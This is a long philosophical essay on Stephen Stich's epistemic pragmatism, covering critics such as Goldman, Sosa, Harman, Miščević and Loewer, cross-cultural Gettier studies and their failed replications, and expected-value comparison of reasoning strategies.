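A follower of Wittgenstein might object that justifications have to stop somewhere, and that anyone who asks "Should we hold justified beliefs?" doesn't understand the words. Stich agrees that justifications have to stop somewhere but denies that they stop at this question. People also want to be happy, and to predict and control what happens around them, and they can sensibly ask whether justified beliefs help them achieve any of these goals.

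### Goldman's reply

When Goldman reviewed *The Fragmentation of Reason*, he took Stich's criticism to depend largely on cultural differences in how people assess beliefs. Stich answered that he had used other cultures only to make the problem vivid. His main point was that our concepts are idiosyncratic. Many alternatives are possible, and ours are special only because we use them. Even if everyone on Earth had the same concept of justification, it would still be one of many possible concepts.

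Goldman also suggested that, if other languages have different concepts for assessing beliefs, "we might simply add the others to our repertoire". Stich has no objection if this means learning to apply them, as an anthropologist learns another society's kinship terms. But someone can learn to apply a standard without caring about it. If some culture values beliefs for agreeing with a sacred text, Stich could become very good at identifying the beliefs that agree with it and still not value them for it. He regards analytic epistemology as this kind of anthropology, applied to our own culture. He often finds it fascinating, but thinks it won't help us decide how to teach children to reason.

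### Evidence from other cultures

Stich's argument needs only possible alternatives, so it doesn't depend on any experiment. But some critics replied that people with very different intuitions about knowledge might be psychologically impossible, and that philosophers can ignore them. Experiments that found such people would answer this objection. They would also create a problem for any philosopher who treats intuitions as evidence, since it would be hard to say why one group's intuitions should count for more than another's.

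In 1988 Stich had one suggestive example. Barry Hallen and J. Olubi Sodipo had studied the words that Yoruba speakers in West Africa use to assess beliefs. Dictionaries translate *mo* as "knowledge" and *gbagbo* as "belief", but Hallen and Sodipo argued that the words actually distinguish what people have witnessed for themselves from what they have not. Most scientific knowledge would not count as *mo*, because people get it from inference or from someone else's report. Stich warned that such evidence is hard to interpret. He later wrote in *Replies to Critics* that the claim of cultural diversity in his 1990 book was "little more than a guess".

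Stich later helped to test it. Winther (2013), reviewing Stich's *Collected Papers, Volume 2*, writes that research by Richard Nisbett and others greatly influenced him. Nisbett's group found that East Asians tend to pay more attention to context and relationships, while Westerners tend to consider objects separately. In *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001) looked for similar differences in judgements about knowledge. They gave short stories to undergraduates at Rutgers University in New Jersey and asked whether the main character "really knows" something or "only believes" it.

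In one story, a falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that he is always right about the temperature, though he does not know this has happened. He comes to believe, correctly, that it is 71 degrees in his room. Most students of European descent and most of East Asian descent said that he only believes this and does not know it, but the students of East Asian descent were much more likely to say so. The difference disappeared in versions where the community's elders had arranged the rewiring, or where everyone in the community had the same ability.

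The most famous result came from a Gettier case, named after the philosopher Edmund Gettier, who argued in 1963 that a person can have a justified true belief that isn't knowledge. Bob believes that his friend Jill drives an American car, because she has driven a Buick for years. Unknown to Bob, a thief has taken the Buick and Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Philosophers usually say that Bob doesn't know that Jill drives an American car, and a large majority of the Western students agreed, but most of the East Asian students and most of those with family origins in the Indian subcontinent said that he does know this.

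Machery, Stich and colleagues (2015) report in *Gettier Across Cultures* that the two Asian groups in the original study had only 23 people each, and that 43% and 39% of them denied that Bob knows. The margin of error for a group of 23 is about 20 percentage points either way, so the study could not establish what most people in either population would say. Ernest Sosa, a leading defender of the use of intuitions in philosophy, also objected that students from different backgrounds might make different assumptions about how likely an owner of an American car is to buy another one, and that they could not answer that the story left out too much. Stich accepted both points, and called the early work "a handful of rather unsophisticated studies".

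The Gettier result did not replicate. FORRT's replication atlas entry *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* records that Kim and Yuan repeated the car case in 2015 and found no evidence of a cultural difference. John Turri presented one of the original Gettier cases in stages to 27 people in India, and 85% of them denied that the protagonist had knowledge. Jennifer Nagel and colleagues tentatively reported no difference between ethnic groups either, though some of their groups were also small.

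Machery and colleagues ran a larger study in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan, with participants answering in their own languages. They collected answers from 521 people but analysed only 245. They left out people who thought the characters' beliefs were not justified, which makes sense in a study of justified true beliefs but removed more than half the sample. In one story, a hospital tells Paul Jones that it has admitted a patient called Mary Jones, and he concludes that his wife is in hospital. The patient is a different Mary Jones, but Paul's wife happens to be in another hospital after a heart attack.

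Participants had to choose whether the character knows or only feels as if he knows. In the Gettier cases, between 65% and 95% chose the second answer, depending on the country and the story. They chose it much less often in a story about ordinary knowledge, so the wording alone does not explain the result. The four countries did not differ significantly on this question. But when asked simply whether the character knows, almost two thirds of the Bengali speakers in India said yes. Machery and colleagues suspect this is because the Bengali verb *jáná* can cover both knowing and believing. That is plausible, though they suggested it only after seeing the answers.

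They conclude that all humans may share a core set of ideas about knowledge, some of them innate. Different cultures could still build different concepts on that core and disagree about other Gettier cases. In Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, a debate on a philosophy news site, Stich and Machery still argue that the wider research shows significant variation between groups in philosophical intuitions. But the car case, which did most to persuade philosophers that intuitions about knowledge depend on culture, is no longer good evidence for that claim.

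Even if everyone shared the same concept of justification, that would not settle how we should reason, just as the fact that nearly everyone likes sugar doesn't make a diet of sugar healthy. Stich points out that we would need to know why everyone has the concept before deciding whether to trust it.

### Sosa's denial that there is a conflict

Sosa thinks that if two groups really mean different things by "knowledge", their views conflict no more than those of two people who rate cars, one by speed and the other by fuel economy. We can value both kinds of "knowledge", just as someone can value owning both a river bank and a bank with money in it.

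Stich replies that the conflict appears as soon as someone has to decide what to believe. Many philosophers accept a rule such as "other things being equal, believe something if believing it would be knowledge". If Charles's belief that it is 71 degrees counts as knowledge under one group's concept but not the other's, then under this rule he should hold the belief according to the first concept but not the second. Similarly, people who value both fast and economical cars still have to choose when they can afford only one. Stich also argues that if a group judges it permissible to kill and rob outsiders, we don't avoid a moral conflict by saying that its members have a different concept of permissibility.

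Sosa can answer that he never set out to give advice. He thinks that epistemology studies the nature, conditions and extent of knowledge. He uses intuitions as evidence about knowledge itself, not the concept of knowledge, much as a chemist studies water. That is a reasonable project, and the failed replications help it, because Sosa agrees that widespread disagreement in intuitions would be a problem. But it doesn't answer Stich's question, because people who have learned exactly what knowledge is can still ask why they should prefer it to something similar.

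### Does being one of many make a standard worthless?

The third step is the weak point in Stich's argument. He claims that only familiarity favours our concept of justification, and infers that most people have no reason to care about it. That inference doesn't hold as a general principle. Someone who grew up speaking Welsh may care deeply about its survival, while knowing that they would have felt the same about Basque if they had grown up in Bilbao. They don't need to show that Welsh is better than every other possible language before it makes sense to teach it to their children.

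Stich doesn't deny this. In 1988 he allowed that even the intrinsic values that shape people's lives may vary from society to society. He also allowed that some people may value justified belief for its own sake, and admitted he had no argument that would change their minds, but he thought there were few of them. So the third step is a prediction about what people value, and he gave no evidence for it beyond his expectation that readers would recognise themselves in it.

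The prediction seems plausible partly because of how Stich describes the people in question. He says they want their reasoning to meet inherited standards, "whatever those standards may be". Hardly anyone wants that. People who love Welsh usually love its sounds and its songs, and don't think of it as "whatever language my parents spoke". Similarly, someone who values justified belief probably values weighing the evidence and being able to answer when a friend asks "How do you know?". They can go on valuing these things after learning that other people value something else, and it would be unfair to call them xenophobes, as Stich does.

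This defends the value of justified belief, but it doesn't help analytic epistemology. People who care about weighing evidence will still care about it even if philosophers discover that "justified" means something else. If the normal-worlds analysis turned out to be exactly right about English, for example, nobody who cares about evidence would start choosing babysitters by their faces. An analysis might help people put into words what they already care about, but it can't give them a reason to care, and it is even less useful to people who don't care about evidence.

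A way of reasoning can also harm its users much more than a language usually does. Patients may die because they chose a treatment by a method they were brought up to respect. Even people who value the method for its own sake have to weigh that value against everything else they want, and they cannot learn how to do so from any analysis of "justified".

Our ordinary standards might still be worth following for their results, and people may have kept them for generations because they work. Stich says he would take an interest in inherited standards if someone showed that they go along with something more widely valued, but showing this would take evidence about results, not about meanings. Most philosophers would see true belief as the obvious result to look for, but Stich argues that our concept of truth is just as idiosyncratic.

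## Should we want a way of reasoning that gives us more true beliefs?

People who give up on analysing the word "justified" can still hold that good reasoning leads to true beliefs. In 1988 Stich seemed not to object to this. He wrote that many of us care very much whether our ways of thinking lead to true beliefs, give us power over nature or make us happy. Two years later, in *The Fragmentation of Reason*, he rejected truth as a standard too.

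### Truth as a standard

The idea of judging a way of thinking by how often it gets things right goes back at least to 1926. In his Gifford Lectures, Alvin Plantinga credits it to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who held, roughly, that our confidence in a belief should equal the proportion of beliefs formed by the same habit that are true. If a mushroom picker habitually takes mushrooms with a certain smell to be edible, and nine in ten of them are, the picker should be about 90% confident in each case.

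Goldman built a theory of justification on a similar idea in a 1979 paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, a number of epistemologists came to see it as a turning point in their subject. Reliabilists can also grade reasoning strategies this way without mentioning justification. In *Foundations of social epistemics*, Goldman applies the same test to social procedures, which he would judge by their tendency to foster true belief.

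"Propensity" matters because a strategy's actual record can mislead. Alston points out that a bad instrument used only once may give the right reading by luck, and that a good one may never be used. So we should judge a strategy by how often it would be right over a long and varied run of cases. Alston also rejects Goldman's idea of a single threshold for reliability. We expect more of our eyesight in good light than of our memories of early childhood, and working out a colleague's motives is harder than either.

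However, a high proportion of true beliefs is not enough, because we can easily avoid false beliefs by believing very little. Someone who believed only trivial truths, such as that two and two make four or that it is either raining or not raining, would have no false beliefs but would know almost nothing. As Piller explains in *Desiring the Truth and Nothing But the Truth*, William James saw that an interest in truth involves wanting both to gain true beliefs and to avoid false ones.

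Goldman therefore added two measures, power and speed, in *Epistemology and Cognition*. Power is roughly how many of the questions that interest a person a strategy can answer correctly. Suppose that a cautious doctor sees 100 patients, diagnoses only 20 of them and is right about 19. A bolder doctor diagnoses 90 of the same patients and is right about 81. The cautious doctor is more reliable, at 95% against 90%, but the bolder one has more power, because she gives 62 more patients a correct diagnosis. Speed matters too, because a method that takes days to reach the right diagnosis is useless for a patient who is having a stroke.

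The bolder doctor also makes nine mistakes to the cautious doctor's one. To choose between them, we have to decide how many correct diagnoses would make up for a wrong one, and that depends on what happens to the patients. Reliability, power and speed together make a much better standard than reliability alone, but we can't decide how to weigh them just by caring about truth.

Still, people have obvious reasons to want a way of reasoning that does well on all three. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* points out that true beliefs about local geography get us to work on time, and that understanding the weather helps us plant our fields in the right season. In *The Fragility of Reason*, Dretske (1992) warned that Stich's book would get the adrenalin pumping, at least in "reactionaries (like me)" who cling to truth.

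### From brain states to TRUTH*

Stich assumes that each belief is a state of someone's brain. A brain state's location and chemical make-up don't make it true or false. It can be true only if something pairs it with a condition that the world might or might not meet. Stich calls this pairing the interpretation function. A belief is true if the condition paired with it holds.

Different functions can assign different truth conditions to the same thing. Miščević (1991), in *Caring About the Truth*, borrows an example from Donald Davidson. The English sentence "Empedocles leaped" sounds very close to the German for "Empedocles loves". The same string of sounds is therefore true in English if he leaped and true in German if he was in love.

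On the theory of the mind that Stich targets, the function we ordinarily use depends mainly on causes. A person's thoughts about Socrates are about him because a long chain of speakers connects their use of the name to him. In a passage that the philosopher Chase Wrenn quotes in *True Belief is not Instrumentally Valuable* (2010), Stich stresses how varied these connections are. The chain that connects parents' thoughts to their children is very different from the one that leads back to Socrates, and both differ from the chains for water and for quarks. Stich thinks the connections have nothing important in common except that common sense accepts them all.

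Stich's main example is the belief that someone would express by saying "Thales drank water". Our interpretation function pairs one part of this belief with an ancient Greek sage and another part with H₂O. Now imagine a liquid that looks and tastes just like water but has a different chemical composition, which philosophers call XYZ. A different function pairs the second part of the belief with anything that is either H₂O or XYZ. This gives the same brain state two conditions:

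- The belief is true if and only if Thales drank H₂O.
- The belief is TRUE* if and only if Thales drank H₂O or XYZ.

If Thales had lived on nothing but XYZ, the belief would be TRUE* but false. Conversely, the belief that there is no water on the sun would be true but not TRUE* if the sun contained XYZ but no H₂O.

Other functions treat names differently. Suppose that the name "Jonah" goes back to one man, but that the adventures in the Bible happened to another, called Samues. "Jonah was a Moabite" is about the first man if causes fix what the name refers to, but about Samues if the name refers to whoever best fits the story. Labinaz (2016), in *Questioning Stephen Stich's Epistemic Pragmatism*, cites evidence that people from different cultures don't all agree about what names refer to.

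We could define endlessly many functions, each with its own truth-like property. In any set of beliefs, the percentage that are true usually differs from the percentage that are TRUE*, so a change that raises one will often lower the other. The genie can therefore offer a person more TRUE* beliefs in exchange for some true ones. Stich asks why anyone should refuse. He thinks we use our function because our culture, or perhaps our biology, happened to give it to us, so valuing true beliefs for their own sake is "a profoundly conservative choice".

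People can value truth, as they can value justification, while knowing that it is one of many possibilities. A better defence of valuing truth is that most people who want a true belief aren't attached to any particular way of pairing brain states with conditions.

### Wanting the truth about something

In 1991, Gilbert Harman argued against Stich by distinguishing two notions of truth. The "transcendent" notion applies to other thinkers' beliefs once we have interpreted them, while the "immanent" notion applies only to sentences in a person's own language of thought, the system of mental sentences in which, on some theories, people think. In the immanent sense, my thought "the bridge is safe" is true if and only if the bridge is safe. I can want not to have that thought unless the bridge is safe, even if I don't know or care how causal chains connect brain states with bridges.

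Stich replies that immanent truth would be an even more conservative thing to value. A schoolboy who has no concept of valence can't state the immanent truth condition of a scientist's belief that hydrogen has a valence of +1. If he values immanent truth, he ought to refuse when the genie offers to fill his head with the concepts and beliefs of leading scientists, because none of the new beliefs could be true in his present language. Stich concludes that people who value immanent truth for its own sake are "epistemic reactionaries".

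This is a good objection to valuing only immanent truth. But a curious schoolboy already wants to know why some gases explode, and he may suspect that he needs new concepts to find out. He can also want, more generally, to believe that things are a certain way only if they are that way, whatever concepts he comes to use.

Miščević's defence centres on this wider aim. His slogan is "To care about the truth of 'p' is to care about p." A man who wonders whether it is true that Mary loves him is interested in Mary, not in his own mind. People want true beliefs in general because beliefs guide action, much as maps do. A collector may prefer an old map of Croatia that is beautiful but wrong, while a traveller needs an accurate one.

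Miščević compares interpretation functions to languages. He tries to say things that are true in Croatian when he speaks Croatian and true in English when he speaks English, but a biologist who knows only English is no less devoted to the truth than he is. In the same way, one biblical scholar may study the man first called Jonah, while another looks for the man in the fish. We would say that both are seeking the truth, but about different people. On Stich's view, Miščević argues, we should regard the second scholar as doing something other than seeking the truth.

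He also imagines an "Impartial Inquirer" who favours no interpretation over any other. This person has a page of formulas that turn out to be false as physics but would all be true if they were about nineteenth-century German operas. An Impartial Inquirer should be delighted to learn this, but most people would not be, just as nobody celebrates on learning that "You have just got a million dollars" is true if "dollars" means "punches".

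Miščević admits that he can't be sure Stich would approve of this character, but Stich doesn't have to. The genie offers to change which beliefs people have, not to reinterpret the ones they already have. So we need to ask what a person with more TRUE* beliefs would be like.

Loewer (1993), in *The Value of Truth*, gives the example of a function just like ours except that it swaps cats and dogs. Suppose the genie gives a pet owner beliefs that are TRUE* in this sense and changes nothing else. Whenever there is a dog at the door, the owner will believe that there is a cat and put out a saucer of fish, so the owner now has a worse mind than before. Now suppose that the genie also rewires the owner's behaviour, so that the belief that used to be about cats makes the owner throw sticks and buy leads. The owner then copes perfectly well, but the obvious description is that the old "cat" state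 is now the "dog" state, and that the owner has true beliefs encoded in different mental states.

Most of Stich's alternatives to truth will usually cause trouble if they differ from it in a way that affects what people do. If they don't, they give people nothing new to want. The exceptions are truth-like properties chosen because beliefs that have them are useful, and those belong to the question of what true beliefs are good for. The argument from rival functions therefore fails as a reason not to value truth for its own sake.

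*Relativism-pragmatism and the goals of cognition* also objects that thinkers don't choose how to interpret their own language of thought, so they can't be blamed for not choosing better. This is correct, but the objection is less effective because Stich's argument doesn't depend on blame. The genie could offer the choice to someone who had never had it before.

### Does an untidy property deserve our interest?

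Stich's argument also gains force because he describes our interpretation function as a jumble of causal patterns that common sense has thrown together, which sounds like something nobody would want. But a precise account of something we value often looks unattractive. Miščević points out that a biologist could replace the word "health" with a long technical chart of what each organ should be doing. A jogger who read the chart might not feel that it described anything she cared about, but she would still care about her health. Loewer makes a similar point about money. It depends entirely on people's attitudes and is not a natural kind (a category like gold or water that exists whatever we think of it), but nobody concludes from this that money is worthless.

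The function may also be less accidental than Stich suggests. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske had argued that a brain state comes to represent a thing when learning gives the state control over behaviour because it indicates that thing. If a bird learns to avoid a bitter kind of butterfly, the state that makes it turn away represents that kind of butterfly. A rival function could pair the state with teapots, but that pairing wouldn't help explain why the bird turns away. If beliefs work like this, tradition isn't the only reason for our choice of function.

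Stich could answer that no theory this neat will match all our everyday judgements about what people believe. In his later replies to critics, he recalls suggesting that linguistics, anthropology, evolutionary biology and the history of science might each need a slightly different notion of reference. There could then be several good functions and no single best one.

That would not make truth unimportant. Miriam Solomon (1994), reviewing Stich's book in *Informal Logic*, notes that if there are several acceptable notions of truth, we only have to give up the idea that a single set of sentences is the true one. Stich shows that some true sentences could count as FALSE*, but not that the rival sets could differ so much that we might exchange all the truths for all the falsehoods.

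Solomon also accuses Stich of inconsistency, because Stich allows scientists to have the goal of discovering important truths about nature. The charge is only partly fair, because on the pragmatic account anything can count as a goal if someone values it for its own sake, including truth. But the goal does fit badly with Stich's prediction that few people will value truth once they understand what it is, since scientists who have read a lot of philosophy of language don't seem to lose interest in nature.

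### Minds that our notion of truth does not fit

Stich's second argument doesn't depend on comparing truth with its rivals. Our interpretation function covers only some possible minds. If the elements of a creature's thoughts don't have the right kind of causal connection with the world, or if it combines them in ways too unlike ours, the function assigns them no truth conditions, so its thoughts are neither true nor false. Such a mind might still have extraordinary practical advantages, but a person who insisted on having true beliefs would have to refuse to have one.

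An older case of Stich's, which he retells in his later replies, shows how our ordinary way of interpreting people can fail. Mrs. T was deeply shocked when President McKinley was assassinated in 1901. In her seventies she began to lose her memory. Shortly before her death, she could still answer "He was assassinated" when asked what had happened to McKinley, but she could not say whether assassinated people die, what death is, or whether she was dead herself. Stich thinks that, by common sense, we would no longer say she believed that McKinley was assassinated.

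Not everyone shares that judgement. Even if it is right, Mrs. T was much worse off than before, so we can't learn from her case whether there are better minds that our notion of truth doesn't apply to. Loewer doubts that there can be beliefs, or states very like beliefs, that are neither true nor false.

There is also reason to think that something like truth would matter to creatures with these strange minds. A creature that finds food and stays away from cliffs must have some internal states that vary with where the food and the cliffs are. A scientist could work out what each state tracks and when it has gone wrong. The philosopher Frances Egan describes how psychologists already do this for human vision, assigning content to a state by asking what feature of the surroundings it tracks. Stich accepts that psychologists would describe Mrs. T's visual system in the same way before and after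 her illness.

So the second argument shows that our everyday notion of truth may be too narrow to be a standard for every possible mind. It gives much less support to the idea that a mind could do well even if its states didn't match the world in any sense.

### Does the argument apply to desires as well?

Harman also thought Stich's argument proves too much. He wrote that one can easily turn it into an argument against caring whether our desires come true, and he left the details "as an exercise for the reader". Goldman made a similar suggestion. Stich says this objection worried him for a long time while he was writing the book, but he has never managed to complete the exercise.

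Stich's answer depends on what the genie offers, which is to change how we form desires so that the world as it is satisfies more of them. This genie would not change the world to fit our desires, as the genie in the lamp does. A woman who longs to be a concert pianist but has no talent for it might come to long for a job in accounts instead. Stich compares this to Stoicism, and thinks few of us are even tempted by the offer.

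He is probably right about that, but the same exercise can be done with desires. A desire is also a brain state, and it needs an interpretation function to make it a desire for one thing rather than another. Ours might pair a certain state of a mother's brain with her son's recovery from an illness. Another function pairs the same state with the recovery of the boy next door, which is then what she WANTS*. If the mere existence of TRUTH* makes it arbitrary to prefer true beliefs, it is equally arbitrary for her to prefer getting what she wants to getting what she WANTS*. Stich judges reasoning by whether it brings about what people value, so his own standard would be as arbitrary as truth.

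The natural answer is that the mother cares about her son, not about functions. Harman and Miščević think we should say the same about belief. If Stich accepts this answer for desires, he has no good reason to reject it for beliefs, so this form of the objection succeeds.

One remaining difference is that the mother can want her son to recover without wanting any beliefs about him, true or false. If she wants to know which medicine to give him, that is because she expects the right answer to help. Without mentioning rival functions, Stich can still ask whether true beliefs help people get what they want.

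### Driving on the right

William Lycan, the most sympathetic of Stich's critics in 1991, agreed that truth is "of dubious philosophical interest" when compared with closely related notions. But he suggested that we should keep it for the same kind of reason that Americans should keep driving on the right. Either side would do, as long as everyone uses the same one. We use the notion of truth to communicate with each other, and replacing it with another would take a lot of effort for no good reason.

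Stich has two doubts about this. He isn't convinced that we make much use of the notion of truth when we communicate. He also thinks that roads are a poor comparison, because there are only two sides to drive on and changing from one to the other is difficult, as Sweden found when it switched. There are many alternatives to truth, and we might reach a better one through a series of small changes. Lycan himself describes an alternative called "gruth", which would serve people better than truth does, though he doubts that natural selection could have produced minds that achieve it.

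Stich's reply weakens the case for never changing our notion of truth, but the comparison with driving also supports a point that his reply doesn't affect. It is an accident that Swedes now drive on the right, but a Swede who drives on the left tomorrow may still be killed. It is also an accident that the words "The ferry leaves at six" mean what they do. But given that meaning, they are true only if the ferry leaves at six, and a passenger who believes them when they are false may miss the ferry. So even if convention gave us our interpretation function, it could still matter very much which of our beliefs are true under it.

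Lycan's argument is therefore best read as a defence of a shared standard. It doesn't show that truth is valuable for its own sake, and he didn't think it was.

### Harry's flight

Stich's case against the usefulness of true beliefs rests largely on the example of a man called Harry, who correctly believes that his plane leaves at 7:45 in the morning. He arrives on time, boards the plane and dies when it crashes. If he had believed that it left at 8:45, he would have missed it and lived.

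Wrenn shows how to construct a rival to truth from this story, using an interpretation function that matches ours except that it swaps the interpretations of these two beliefs. Under this function, the belief that the plane leaves at 8:45 is TRUE*, and so are all of Harry's other true beliefs. Harry would have been better off with TRUE* beliefs than with true ones. Stich concludes that it is surely not always best to have true beliefs, and that anyone who thinks they are useful needs to argue for that.

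The story proves that a true belief can be worse for someone than a false one, but it doesn't show that true beliefs aren't useful. Wrenn, who rejects truth's usefulness on other grounds, compares truth to a moped, which can be a good way to get to work even though there are faster and more reliable ways.

Loewer replies that we shouldn't judge a strategy by one unlucky result. Suppose you can bet $1,000 at even odds that a card drawn from a full pack will not be an ace. You will win 48 times out of 52, so the bet is worth about $846 on average. If the card is an ace, you would have done better to bet the other way, but you still made the right bet. In the same way, finding out when your plane leaves can be the right strategy even if it happens to turn out badly.

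Loewer adds numbers to the example and changes the times slightly. Harry's plane is equally likely to leave at eight or nine, and there is a 2% chance that the eight o'clock plane will crash. He has to leave home an hour before his flight. The table gives the value of each result to Harry, with higher numbers for better results.

| | Flight at eight, safe | Flight at eight, crashes | Flight at nine |
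|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves home at seven | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Leaves home at eight | 8 | 8 | 11 |

If Harry finds out nothing, he does best to leave at seven, which has an expected value of 9.9. Suppose instead that he always learns the true time. When the flight is at eight he leaves at seven, for an expected value of 0.98 × 10 = 9.8. When it is at nine he leaves at eight, and gets 11. The average of the two is 10.4. If he always gets the time wrong, he misses the eight o'clock flight, for 8, or waits at the airport for the nine o'clock one, for 10. That averages 9. (Loewer prints 8.9, apparently because of a slip in the arithmetic.)

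So on average Harry does better with the true time than with the wrong one, even though a true belief may kill him. The numbers are artificial, since most people would rate their own death much lower than 0, and planes crash far less often than one time in 50. But we can still use them to work out what it would take for Stich's example to be typical. With these values, Harry would be better off with the wrong time only if more than 30% of eight o'clock flights crashed and he didn't know it. If he did know, he could learn the true time and stay at home.

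This also shows what is odd about Harry's TRUE* beliefs. Stich later describes such beliefs as mostly true, with the rest being more useful than the truth. Anyone should be glad to accept them from a genie. But without a genie, Harry could aim at them only if he knew which plane was going to crash. As Loewer says, that knowledge would be a true belief, and much more valuable than a true belief about the departure time. Harry could then believe the correct time and not get on the plane.

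Loewer's argument has limits, most of which he points out himself. He assumes an ideal reasoner, whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. He also leaves out the time, effort and money it takes to find things out, which can outweigh the benefit of a true belief. His argument covers only beliefs that bear on a decision, so it gives nobody a reason to count the bricks in a neighbour's wall. And the calculation can go wrong when people badly misjudge the risks they face, though he thinks experience shows that we usually don't. People who check accurate timetables catch more trains, and doctors who run tests before treating their patients get better results.

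A pragmatist can accept all of this. Loewer measures the value of true beliefs by how they are likely to benefit the person who holds them, which is how Stich wants to judge reasoning in general. On Loewer's calculation, truth is therefore valuable as a means, and usefulness is still the standard by which we judge it.

Labinaz similarly objects that Stich never explains the alternatives to truth in enough detail to compare them with truth. He adds that a false belief would have saved Harry only by accident. Until Stich describes an alternative that people could recognise and pursue, we have no reason to change how we reason.

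The first part of this is too strong. Stich defines TRUTH* quite precisely for the belief about Thales, and it is easy to do the same for Harry. But Labinaz is right that neither definition gives anyone a strategy to follow. Stich could reply that the genie experiment deliberately ignores feasibility, which is a fair answer if we are asking only what we would want in principle. The reply fails when we are criticising how real people reason, because Stich himself then requires an alternative that is "both pragmatically superior and feasible". Harry has no such alternative, because he can't tell which planes will crash.

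## How does the pragmatic account decide which way of reasoning is better?

Stich holds that the better of two reasoning strategies is the one more likely to bring about what the relevant person values for its own sake. Philosophers call this view epistemic pragmatism. Stich proposes applying it with a method that people already use for more ordinary choices.

### Multiplying probabilities by values

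Someone who wants to compare two strategies begins by listing the possible outcomes of adopting each one. In a passage that Kornblith quotes, Stich tells them to estimate how probable each outcome is and give it a number for how much the person values it. They then multiply the two numbers for each outcome and add up the results:

EV(strategy) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ.

Here p₁ is the probability of the first outcome if the person adopts the strategy, and v₁ is the value of that outcome. EV is the expected value, and the strategy with the higher EV is better.

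Stich asks for outcomes to be valued with cardinal numbers, which show how much better one outcome is than another, because ranking them from best to worst isn't enough. Nearly everyone would rather lose ten minutes than a finger, but a carpenter can't decide from that preference alone whether to spend ten minutes every morning checking the saw. The carpenter also has to know how much worse it would be to lose a finger, and how far the check reduces the risk.

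The list includes only things that the person values for their own sake. This usually excludes money, which people value for what it buys, and a correct diagnosis, which they value for what it does for the patient. Solomon reports that Stich's main examples are health, happiness and the welfare of one's children, which Stich thinks our biology probably disposes us to value. In 1988 Stich warned that there may be no way of thinking that simultaneously maximises everything people value. Someone who cares about several of these things has to decide how much of one to give up for another.

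Solomon objects that Stich says little about how to do this, except that it is "no easy task". She adds that people misjudge how much they will value things in the future, so they may be as bad at pursuing happiness as they are at pursuing truth. Labinaz similarly objects that it is hard to detect any connection between using a particular reasoning strategy and having a fulfilling life.

These objections aren't crippling, because Stich's calculation compares two strategies rather than putting a number on a whole life, and whatever stays the same under both strategies cancels out. To choose between two ways of estimating how long it takes to get to the station, we need to know how many trains each would make a person miss, how much time each would make them waste on the platform, and how much they mind. Rough numbers are often enough, because one strategy may be better on any plausible estimate.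 When the answer depends on which estimate we use, reliabilists face the same difficulty. A reliabilist choosing between a cautious doctor and a bold one also needs to know how bad a wrong diagnosis is.

The calculation determines which strategy is better, but the person using the strategy doesn't have to do the calculation. On this account, people can reason well without having heard of expected value.

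### Whose values, and compared with what?

One of Stich's two conditions on the calculation is that it must use the values of the person whose interests are relevant to the purpose of the evaluation, usually the person who uses or might use the strategy. If we want to know whether Smith should change how she reasons, we look at what Smith values.

But the values used to judge a way of reasoning don't have to be those of the person using it. Parents choosing a doctor want someone whose reasoning will serve their child. The doctor may care more about finishing early, so a hasty method of diagnosis could be the best one by the doctor's values and a terrible one by the parents'. On Stich's view both evaluations can be correct, because they concern different people's values.

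Circumstances matter as well as values. A habit of trusting strangers may serve someone well in a village where everyone knows each other but harm the same person in a city. Stich therefore accepts that one way of thinking may be better for him and another for someone else, which has led critics to accuse him of relativism.

The other condition is that only feasible alternatives count. In a passage that Labinaz quotes, Stich suggests that when we ask whether people are reasoning well, we may really want to know whether their way of reasoning is "at least as good as any feasible alternative". On this view, a strategy can be bad only by being worse than another that the person could use. If a shopper has no calculator, adding up rounded prices isn't bad reasoning just because a calculator would give a more exact total.

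Which alternatives are feasible depends in turn on why we are asking. Stich borrows this idea from William James, who wanted to know the "cash value" of a question, meaning what people would do differently depending on the answer. Suppose a ward sister wants to know how her nurses should judge which patients are getting worse tonight. The only feasible methods are the ones the nurses already know. If a medical school is planning a course to teach for the next twenty years, methods that take a year to learn are feasible too. The nurses' present method could therefore be the best one for tonight and still be a poor choice for the course.

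Stich takes this way of asking questions from James, but not James's notorious theory of truth. James wrote that the true is only what is expedient in our way of thinking, and many readers took this to mean that a belief is true if it is useful. Stich doesn't redefine "true", but he denies that we should aim at truth. Solomon places him with James rather than with Charles Sanders Peirce, the other founder of American pragmatism, because Stich replaces truth with human goals such as health and happiness. Peirce had connected truth with what investigators would agree on if they inquired far enough.

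The feasibility condition could excuse almost anyone's reasoning. If we count only the methods that a gambler knows and is willing to use now, there may be no feasible alternative to the gambler's fallacy, and we would have to say that the gambler reasons as well as possible. James's question prevents this. We usually ask about gamblers' reasoning because we might improve it, for example by spending ten minutes explaining how dice work. A better method is feasible for anyone who can follow the explanation.

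### Why should anyone care about the result?

The main argument for the pragmatic account starts from the seemingly reasonable demand that a theory of how we should reason explain why it matters whether we reason that way. Samuels and colleagues call this the Value Condition, and Kornblith makes the same demand. Being told that your belief is unjustified is supposed to give you a reason to drop it, and philosophers should be able to say where that reason comes from. Kornblith thinks desires are a promising source, since wanting something gives a person a reason to care about it.

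The philosopher W. V. Quine had already compared this part of epistemology to engineering, calling it "the technology of truth-seeking". Engineers building a bridge for forty-tonne lorries can work out which designs are good without deciding whether lorries ought to cross the river. Once someone sets the goal, it is a question of fact which method best achieves it. But Kornblith points out that Quine doesn't explain why truth should be the goal. Stich lets each person's values set the goal. People already care about what they value, so they don't need to be persuaded to care which strategy is more likely to bring it about.

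The pragmatic account judges ways of reasoning by how likely they are to lead to what people value. This gives it a clear advantage over reflective equilibrium and conceptual analysis, since people can learn that their reasoning passes either test and still wonder why they should care. When Stich decides how to reform institutions or improve his own habits of thought, he wants to know which decision is most likely to lead to what he values.

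The pragmatic account has a smaller advantage over truth-based accounts, because anyone who wants true beliefs already has a reason to care how reliable a strategy is. At most, the Value Condition shows that reliabilists need to explain why reliability should matter to people who don't want true beliefs for their own sake. Kornblith also worries that Stich gives the result too much importance. If a verdict already accounts for everything a person wants, the person has nothing left to weigh against it, and Kornblith doubts that such a verdict is about rationality at all.

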